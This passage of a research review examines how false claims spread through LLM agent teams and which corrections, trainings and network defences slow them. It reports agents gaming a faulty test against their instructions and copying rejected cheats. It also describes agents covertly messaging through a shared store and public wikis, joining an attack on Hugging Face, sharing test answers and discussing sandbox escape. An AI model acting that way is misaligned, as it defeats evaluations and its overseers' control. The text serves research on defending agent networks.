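The same study compared four countermeasures, again with Qwen3-8B in fully connected teams and a fabricator that fell silent in round 5. The table gives the results in round 10.

| Measure | Honest agents that accept the claim | Claims that all five honest agents accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently, from the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
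| "Official source" tag on genuine web pages, from the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false, before round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The tags probably failed because the genuine pages never mentioned the invented wristband or its equivalents, so marking those pages as official did not contradict the false claim. By the end of round 5, the refuting article was competing with five supporting articles from the fabricator and up to 25 more from the honest agents, while each search returned only three results. The notice went straight into each agent's messages, so no agent could miss it.

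The notice also had an advantage over a general reminder, because its sender must already know that the claim is false, and few operators will. We can fairly conclude that a correction works much better when it is sent directly to every agent than when agents have to come across it, and that a vague call for caution does little for this model.

Four rounds after the notice, 27.8% of the agents still accepted the claim. Either the notice never convinced them or they relapsed, and the study can't separate the two because it reports only group shares. The relapse rate could have been anywhere from zero to roughly 8% of the corrected agents per round. The upper figure assumes that the notice convinced every agent in round 6, so that relapse alone produced the 27.8%.

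In a well-mixed team with R = 3 and the illustrative rates used earlier for Niu and colleagues' model, the share of agents carrying the claim eventually settles at about 8% if corrected agents relapse at 8% per round, and at about 1% if they relapse at 0.8% per round.

### How agents lose a correction

Agents that work on long tasks usually keep a written memory and rewrite it as they work. *KEEPER* (2026), a study of such memories, describes a relapse. An agent's memory said that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance, when the agent was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next rewrite corrected the location but kept the error about the pot. Later the location was wrong again, although the agent had not moved.

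The error about the pot became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never wrote down that the pot was empty. An operator searching the memory for the false statement would have counted this as a recovery. In the epidemic model, though, an agent that has merely forgotten a claim is susceptible, because it has no correction at hand when the claim comes back. One example is not enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to check whether an agent's notes contain the correction, as well as whether the false claim is gone.

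Telling an agent that it is wrong does not necessarily change what it has stored in memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal assistants that go along with a user's mistake and then store it. With no correction, one assistant failed 36.3% of later tasks in the same domain. The failure rate was 33.6% after two turns in which the user took the mistake back, and 30.3% after two turns spent explicitly editing the memory. The corresponding rates for a second assistant were 37.9%, 35.1% and 31.6%. One strong instruction at the moment of writing to memory worked as well as two turns of editing afterwards. These were single assistants talking to a user, and an agent may treat another agent's retraction differently.

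Whether a correction can work also depends on what the notes contain. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared memories that keep only a conclusion with memories that keep the source it came from. When the stored conclusion was wrong and the source was missing, the model repeated the wrong value or declined to answer, and no correction led it to the true value. When the source was in memory, a vague hint that something was wrong was enough for the model to recalculate the answer correctly, and a hint pointing to the wrong error did not mislead it.

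In the heat-pump team, a forecasting agent that has stored only "400,000 units a year" has nothing to recheck when the budgeting agent objects. If it has also stored the web page's address, it can recheck the page and see how weak the source is. Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiments suggest that chains of agents tend to drop this kind of detail.

### What discussion corrects

Agents might also correct one another without a notice from outside, but they rarely did in debates run by Becker and colleagues. In teams of five answering commonsense questions, only 10% to 36% of the agents that had read a false passage and started with a wrong answer gave the right one in their last turn.

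A team votes or reaches a consensus after three to five turns, so a misinformed agent has two to four chances to change its mind after its opening answer. Spread over those chances, the recoveries give a correction rate of roughly 3% to 20% per round. This is mostly higher than the 0% to 2.5% that Xie and colleagues fitted to teams building on a planted error, where nobody had a reason to look for the error, and lower than the 25% in the earlier illustration of Niu and colleagues' model.

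Debating teams can look more robust than this because a team may answer correctly while one of its members remains wrong. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a simple majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but never talked. With one misinformed agent out of three, the debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. When the uninformed majority won, it had usually outvoted the misinformed agent without convincing it, so that agent would still hold the false belief if the team moved on to a related task.

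When most of the agents were misinformed, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the silent vote, presumably because the agents' disagreements led them back to the model's existing knowledge. But when all three agents had read the false passage, their accuracy after debate was still 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that had not read it.

The researchers also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 points for one model and 8 for another. The researchers suggest that the verifier came too late, since the agents had already stated their solutions. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, adding observers with no evidence of their own made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but the groups moved towards uncertainty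 rather than the truth.

Other agents are still better placed than the carrier to name an error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared as someone else's message than when it appeared, in the same words, in their own reasoning. Asking the model to distrust itself did not have this effect. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found a similar reluctance in older models, which seldom retracted wrong answers even when they knew enough to do so. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), older models told to correct false statements in their input still followed them 31% of the time. Cross-checking by other agents therefore seems a better way to raise the correction rate than telling each agent to review itself.

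### When a rejected example stays in view

A correction can also fail because the corrected material remains visible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. An agent can copy a cheat without believing anything false, so the rates below do not measure how readily agents adopt false claims, but they do show how agents treat another agent's work after someone has rejected it.

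Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the answer it expected, counted as cheats. Fourteen of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

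When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their colleagues' code. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Vaid then added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Copying fell from 96%, but 68% of agents still copied the cheat.

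In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid describes no comparison group that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In a different experiment, the cheating rate with nothing in the record was 4 of 68 agents or 30 of 68, depending on whether the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The audit experiment is therefore better evidence that a rejected cheat keeps much of its influence.

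Agents have a good reason to keep copying a rejected cheat, since it shows a method that passes a test nothing else will pass. They have no such reason to copy a refuted sales figure, but the budgeting agent has to repeat the figure of 400,000 to dispute it, and a later agent that skims the shared file could pick up the number and miss the objection. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the copying.

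#### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no marks of acceptance. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the live agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

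Shared circumstances, rather than transmission, probably explain some of that gap. Only six agents read the planted cheat, at most 3% of the 191 live agents, yet 11% cheated in the next round. Most of these agents must have found the trick by themselves. Seeing honest colleagues fail the faulty test may have pushed them towards it, since seeing six colleagues fail raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating could spread widely or not at all on the same network, depending on the task.

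#### Warnings, and what a fresh start does

When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In small teams, one cheat in an unmarked record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings help, as replies do in the rumour models, and a second warning seems worth sending.

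Timing mattered even more than the number of warnings. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it did not. A checking step that wrongly approves a claim may therefore do more harm than no check, because it weakens later objections.

Vaid then tested whether the behaviour lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so restarting the agent removed most of the effect. An operator could also restart agents to counter a false claim, provided that the claim is not in the notes, but in the experiments with self-spreading ideas the notes usually contained the idea.

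All these figures depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Treating carriers differently from attackers

Many defences for agent teams look for the attacker and cut it off. The persistence results suggest that this will often come too late. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by defending some teams against only the attacking agents and others against both the attackers and the honest agents they had converted. Leaving the converted agents alone raised the attack's success after three rounds by 11% when attackers had poisoned agents' memories and by 30% when they had exploited agents' tools.

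Their defence uses a neural network to classify every agent in every round as harmless, attacking or infected. An infected agent is one that answered properly at first but no longer does. The network uses the text of the messages, how that text has changed since the last round, and who wrote to whom. The defence replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. Infected agents stay in the team, but a language model removes the harmful content from their replies before the others read them.

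The table gives the share of agents that behaved as the attacker wanted after three rounds, in teams running GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that looks only for the original attackers.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False context, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| False context, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
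| Harmful use of tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Rewriting a carrier's replies lowers the exposure it causes but leaves its memory unchanged. In the formula of Niu and colleagues, cutting exposure by some factor lowers R as much as shortening the time until the carrier is corrected by the same factor. However, the operator can never stop filtering, because the carrier is still there. In teams of 50 agents with the defence running, the attack's success fell only from 10.2% to 9.2% over three rounds, so few carriers seem to have recovered by themselves.

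The detector also relies on the assumption that infection can arrive only through a channel, so Zhou and colleagues train it to discount any "infected" label for an agent with no attacking or infected neighbour. The Mandela experiment contradicts this assumption, because agents that search a shared web can pick up a claim from an article by an agent they have never exchanged a message with. For such teams, the detector would need to treat shared documents as channels too. It also needs labelled examples of attacks to train on, and at least one round of messages before it can act.

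### Training as a vaccine

An operator could also make agents resistant before any false claim reaches them. Raza and colleagues tested their method, which trains models on labelled falsehoods, on four small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The training text combined ordinary questions and answers with 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, taken from fact-checkers. The claims and their corrections made up 5% of the text.

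On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models' rejection rate for new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, while their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by only half a point. Larger doses added little benefit. Mistral-7B rejected 79.0% of new false claims with a 5% dose, 83.5% with 10% and 85.0% with 20%, while its MMLU score fell from 57.9 to 57.1 and then 55.2.

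Training on one subject gave weaker protection on others. A model trained on false claims about health alone rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, but 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. An agent team trained on last year's market rumours would probably resist next year's less well.

If we count every claim a model fails to reject as an adoption, the training cut adoptions from 54.2% to 24.0%, an efficacy of about 0.56. Even Mistral-7B with the 10% dose reached only 0.69. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, hardening every agent stops a claim only if efficacy is above 0.68, so the training would at best barely be enough there.

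That calculation is optimistic, because the researchers presented the false claims to a single model. They did not test a claim that arrives in a colleague's report, that several colleagues repeat, or that a decision depends on without stating it. They also did not measure how often the trained models reject true claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100% on their rejection test. They acknowledge the risk of over-refusal but leave it to later work.

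#### Training that includes true messages

Kanaan and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a working agent. They trained two small models to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the actions requested in 249 genuine ones. They then tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims and on 203 genuine requests. In half of the tests, the model first had to rate how credible the message was.

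| Model and test | Harmful actions before training | Harmful actions after | Genuine requests carried out before | Genuine requests carried out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates message first | 77.5% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rates message first | 86.8% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

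The efficacy was 0.65 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma with the rating step, and 0.23 and 0.53 without it. Without the step, Llama's result varied so much between training runs that there may be no benefit over ordinary training. Agents in a team rarely rate one another's messages, so the lower figures are more realistic. An operator could add a rating step to the workflow, which would require an extra question for each message.

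Models that Kanaan and colleagues trained only on genuine notices became more dangerous than untrained ones. With the rating step, Llama's rate of harmful actions rose from 77.5% to 97.2%. Practice in carrying out requests had made the models more willing to carry out any request. A company that trains agents to follow its internal procedures may unknowingly weaken them in the same way.

### When resistance also blocks the truth

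The table shows that, after training, Llama carried out almost as many genuine requests as before when it had to rate them first, while Gemma refused about one in six. The forewarning in the instructions had reduced Gemini-3.6-Flash's compliance with genuine requests far more.

None of these tests covers the case that matters most for recovery, in which a hardened agent already holds a false claim and a colleague sends the correct one. The closest is Hussain and Nielbo's test of a reflection prompt, which made models less open to correction. Resistance to correction can have a large effect on an outbreak, because R is proportional to the chance of adoption divided by the correction rate. If hardening cuts adoption by 56%, as the training of Raza and colleagues did, but also makes agents respond to corrections 56% less often, R does not change, because fewer agents become carriers but each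 carrier spreads the claim for more than twice as long.

Hardening also protects whatever an agent believed first, so it helps most before a false claim arrives and can do harm in a team where the claim is already common. For that team, it would be safer to send the correction and clear the false articles and notes before adding the warning. Nobody has yet compared this order with the reverse.

Making agents respond to evidence instead of making them more stubborn may avoid part of the trade-off. Keeping the original source had this effect in *Reclaim Evaluation*, and step-by-step reasoning had it in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. Neither method helps with a claim that an agent cannot derive or look up, such as the notice about a moved appointment.

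## Agent networks in use: where the hubs are

Hardening hubs first saves effort only if a network has hubs and someone can find and reach them. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, hubs were far more useful to an attacker in a network with very unevenly distributed connections than in a nearly even one, so it matters which of these a network in use resembles.

### Who reads whom on Moltbook

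Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, the social network on which Papadopoulos and colleagues found no self-sustaining spread of ideas. Its agents post on topic boards and comment on one another's posts. More than 2.6 million agents had registered by 12 February 2026, two weeks after the launch, but few took part. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped the first week's comments and replies as 209,504 directed links between 22,021 agents. The average agent had 19 links, the median agent had 5 and the most active had 16,879. Only 13% of links were reciprocated.

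Each link runs from the commenter to the author of the post, but a claim in the post travels the other way. The number of agents that commented on an author's posts is therefore the minimum number that read them. Multiplying this number by the number of agents the author commented on, as in the earlier rule for one-way channels, and dividing by the 209,504 links gives the author's contribution to the network's average number of further contacts. The table shows the result for six of the most influential agents.

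| Agent | Agents that commented on its posts | Agents it commented on | Further contacts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| eudaemon_0 | 1,244 | 2,368 | 14.1 |
| MoltReg | 873 | 141 | 0.6 |
| SelfOrigin | 752 | 2 | 0.01 |
| DuckBot | 707 | 137 | 0.5 |
| Dominus | 681 | 484 | 1.6 |
| Senator_Tommy | 643 | 300 | 0.9 |

By this measure, hardening eudaemon_0 would do more good than hardening the other five together. SelfOrigin has more than half as many commenters as eudaemon_0, but it rarely comments on anyone, so it would seldom pick up a claim on the site. It matters only if it gets a false claim from its owner or from something it reads elsewhere. The figures are better for ranking agents than for predicting outbreaks, because an agent that does not relapse can pass a claim on only once.

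Few agents combine the two roles as eudaemon_0 does. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first twelve days, found no overlap between the twenty most prominent commenters and the twenty most prominent recipients of comments. This split should make it harder for a claim to spread through Moltbook than the agents' degrees suggest. In the earlier example, separating the agents that gather information from those that broadcast it tripled the threshold.

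*MoltGraph* (2026) covers a longer period, 30 days, and 11,874 agents. The best-connected 1% held 10% to 12% of all links, compared with about 8% in the very uneven network of Passaro and colleagues. The 1% with the highest betweenness held 46% of total betweenness. On Moltbook, agents that bridge groups may therefore be better targets for immunization than those with the most links. The number of links per agent fits a power law poorly, so results about vanishing epidemic thresholds in scale-free networks may not apply exactly.

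### Who could harden them

Moltbook's agents belong to many owners. Each owner can change their own agent's instructions or model, but has little reason to add protection that mostly benefits other people's agents. The platform cannot edit the agents, but it has the full record of comments and can rank, label or remove posts. It could also ask the owners of the top hundred accounts to add a warning.

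Someone without the full record could use a form of acquaintance immunization by picking comments at random and approaching the owners of the accounts that received them. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions, so nearly half of the comments picked would lead to that group.

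The developers of agent software such as OpenClaw could instead put a warning in the default instructions. This would reach hubs without anyone having to find them, but it would also make agents across the whole network reject more true messages. A warning would not help where a person writes the posts. Moltbook's checks on whether an account belonged to an agent were weak or absent in its first weeks, and both Li and colleagues and Price and colleagues caution that people may have written or prompted some of the activity.

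### Networks that agents build for themselves

Moltbook's hubs may result from the site's ranking of posts or from the people behind the accounts. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* tests whether hubs also form when language models choose their own contacts. It is an experiment with 100 agents, not an observation of a deployed system.

Each network starts with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The two types differ in model, size or assigned role. At each step, a program pairs a new agent with existing ones or existing agents with each other. One agent in each pair writes a message to persuade the other to connect, and the other decides how strong the link should be. The agents then pool partial evidence to answer questions, or debate the answers.

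Agent types that were already prominent attracted more links, a pattern called preferential attachment. In some set-ups, more capable models became central, and true evidence then spread through the network. In others, the assigned roles put weaker models at the centre, and the network amplified hallucinations.

Part of this result comes from the experiment's design, because the program offers agents of prominent types as contacts more often. A directory or search tool in a real network could easily do the same, and its operator could adjust the strength of that preference. In the experiment, weakening the preference improved the answers when weaker models were central, and strengthening it helped when stronger models were. Whoever controls how agents find each other can therefore influence which agents become hubs, as well as harden the ones that do.

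### A shared board is also a hub

The best-connected point in a network may be a message board instead of an agent. On Moltbook, a board called "general" held 70% of the English-language posts that Li and colleagues sorted by topic. Price and colleagues linked every two agents that had posted on the same board. This gave about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, about three fifths of all possible pairs. When they left out every board with more than 100 members, only 804 agents remained, in 99 communities.

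Agents have also turned systems built for other purposes into message boards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined records at OpenAI. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 of them began leaving text for one another in the shared store from which they downloaded software. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

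The board grew quickly because a new agent only had to find one place. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. In network terms, the board is a node with about 1,200 channels.

Practices also spread through the board. When the message list became unwieldy, one agent made a separate inbox for its replies. About eight hours later another agent set up its own inbox, and within about seven minutes a third had looked at that inbox and copied the idea.

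A mistaken belief also spread among the agents. They concluded from a paper about the test that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had set up no such check. About ten hours after the board opened, the agent that had started it passed this belief to a newcomer, which then organised hundreds of agents in projects based on it. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks that traced back to the newcomer. Some agents probably took the belief straight from the paper, so the case does not show how often reading the board led an agent to adopt it.

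Reuters reported a similar case in September 2026, in which researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were OpenAI's and were working on a test of web research. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they used 3,700 different names over six weeks, and some of their posts shared test answers. Names averaged about four edits each, so most contributed little, but any agent that opened the wiki could read what the others had left.

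### Why hardening agents does not clean a board

In epidemiology, a reservoir is a place where an infection persists between outbreaks, as cholera can in river water. A shared file or board can be a reservoir for a false claim, because a post stays there until someone removes it. On the OpenAI agents' board, messages remained even when a technical reset returned their author's memory to an earlier state. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages, after most of the first group had stopped running.

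An example with invented numbers shows how this affects R. Suppose that each hour, ten agents that have not seen a false post read it, each adopts the claim with probability 0.3, and half of those that adopt it post it themselves. Each post then leads to an average of 1.5 further posts for every hour it stays readable, so R is 1.5 times the post's lifetime in hours.

| Time a post stays readable | R without hardening | Efficacy needed in all agents to bring R below 1 |
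|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | None |
| 2 hours | 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 hours | 15 | 0.93 |
| 100 hours | 150 | 0.993 |

In practice, new readers would run out before R reached the largest values in the table. But the table still shows why a long-lived post can spread despite any realistic hardening. The training that Raza and colleagues tested had an efficacy of about 0.56, which would be enough here only if posts disappeared within about an hour and a half. Even when R is below 1, hardening does not remove the source post. With an efficacy of 0.9, a post that 1,200 agents each read once would still convert about 36 of them.

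A board doesn't judge the claims posted on it, so a defender can't protect it with a warning and has to control what it holds. An operator can check posts before they appear, delete false ones, let old ones expire or split one large board into several. Checking a post once before it appears protects every reader, much as hardening a hub does, although a wrong approval can do harm, as in Vaid's experiments. Deleting a false post is probably more reliable than adding a correction, which readers can miss, as in the Mandela experiment.

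Clearing a board once is not enough either. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages earlier agents had left. Less than a day after the next agents started running, some were leaving messages in the new copy. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites.

### What the maps leave out

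Published maps of the same network can differ in how many contacts they show for its most important agent. Li and colleagues count 1,244 agents that commented on eudaemon_0's posts and 2,368 that it commented on. Price and colleagues, whose data run four days longer, count 423 and 401 respectively. By the earlier formula, the agent adds 14.1 further contacts in the first map and only about 1.6 in the second. The second map is missing many links because Moltbook supplied at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. It contains about 192,000 comments, whereas *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) collected more than 1.8 million up to the same date. The missing links mostly belong to the most popular posts, so hubs lose the most links.

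Even a complete record of comments would leave out agents that read a post without commenting, and those agents can still carry its claim into their work elsewhere. The records of the OpenAI agents' board are fuller, since METR could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them. But agents also used other boards and outside services, and many individual records are missing some activity. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they made errors. For the public wikis, Reuters quotes a warning that all estimates are incomplete.

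Agent hubs also come and go. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of Moltbook accounts acted only once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* examined the network day by day and found no stable central agents. On the OpenAI agents' board, an automated analysis ranked eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July, less than four days after the first message. A defender who took a day to find and harden the hub agents might protect ones that had already left, while "general" or the software store would still be there.

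These observations come from a public site in its first weeks and from boards that agents improvised. They do not show how agents are connected in the teams that companies run for ordinary work, where a designer often chooses the coordinator and so knows the hub in advance. No one appears to have published a trial that hardened hubs in some groups of a deployed network and random agents in others, then compared how far a false claim spread. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' experiment with teams of six.
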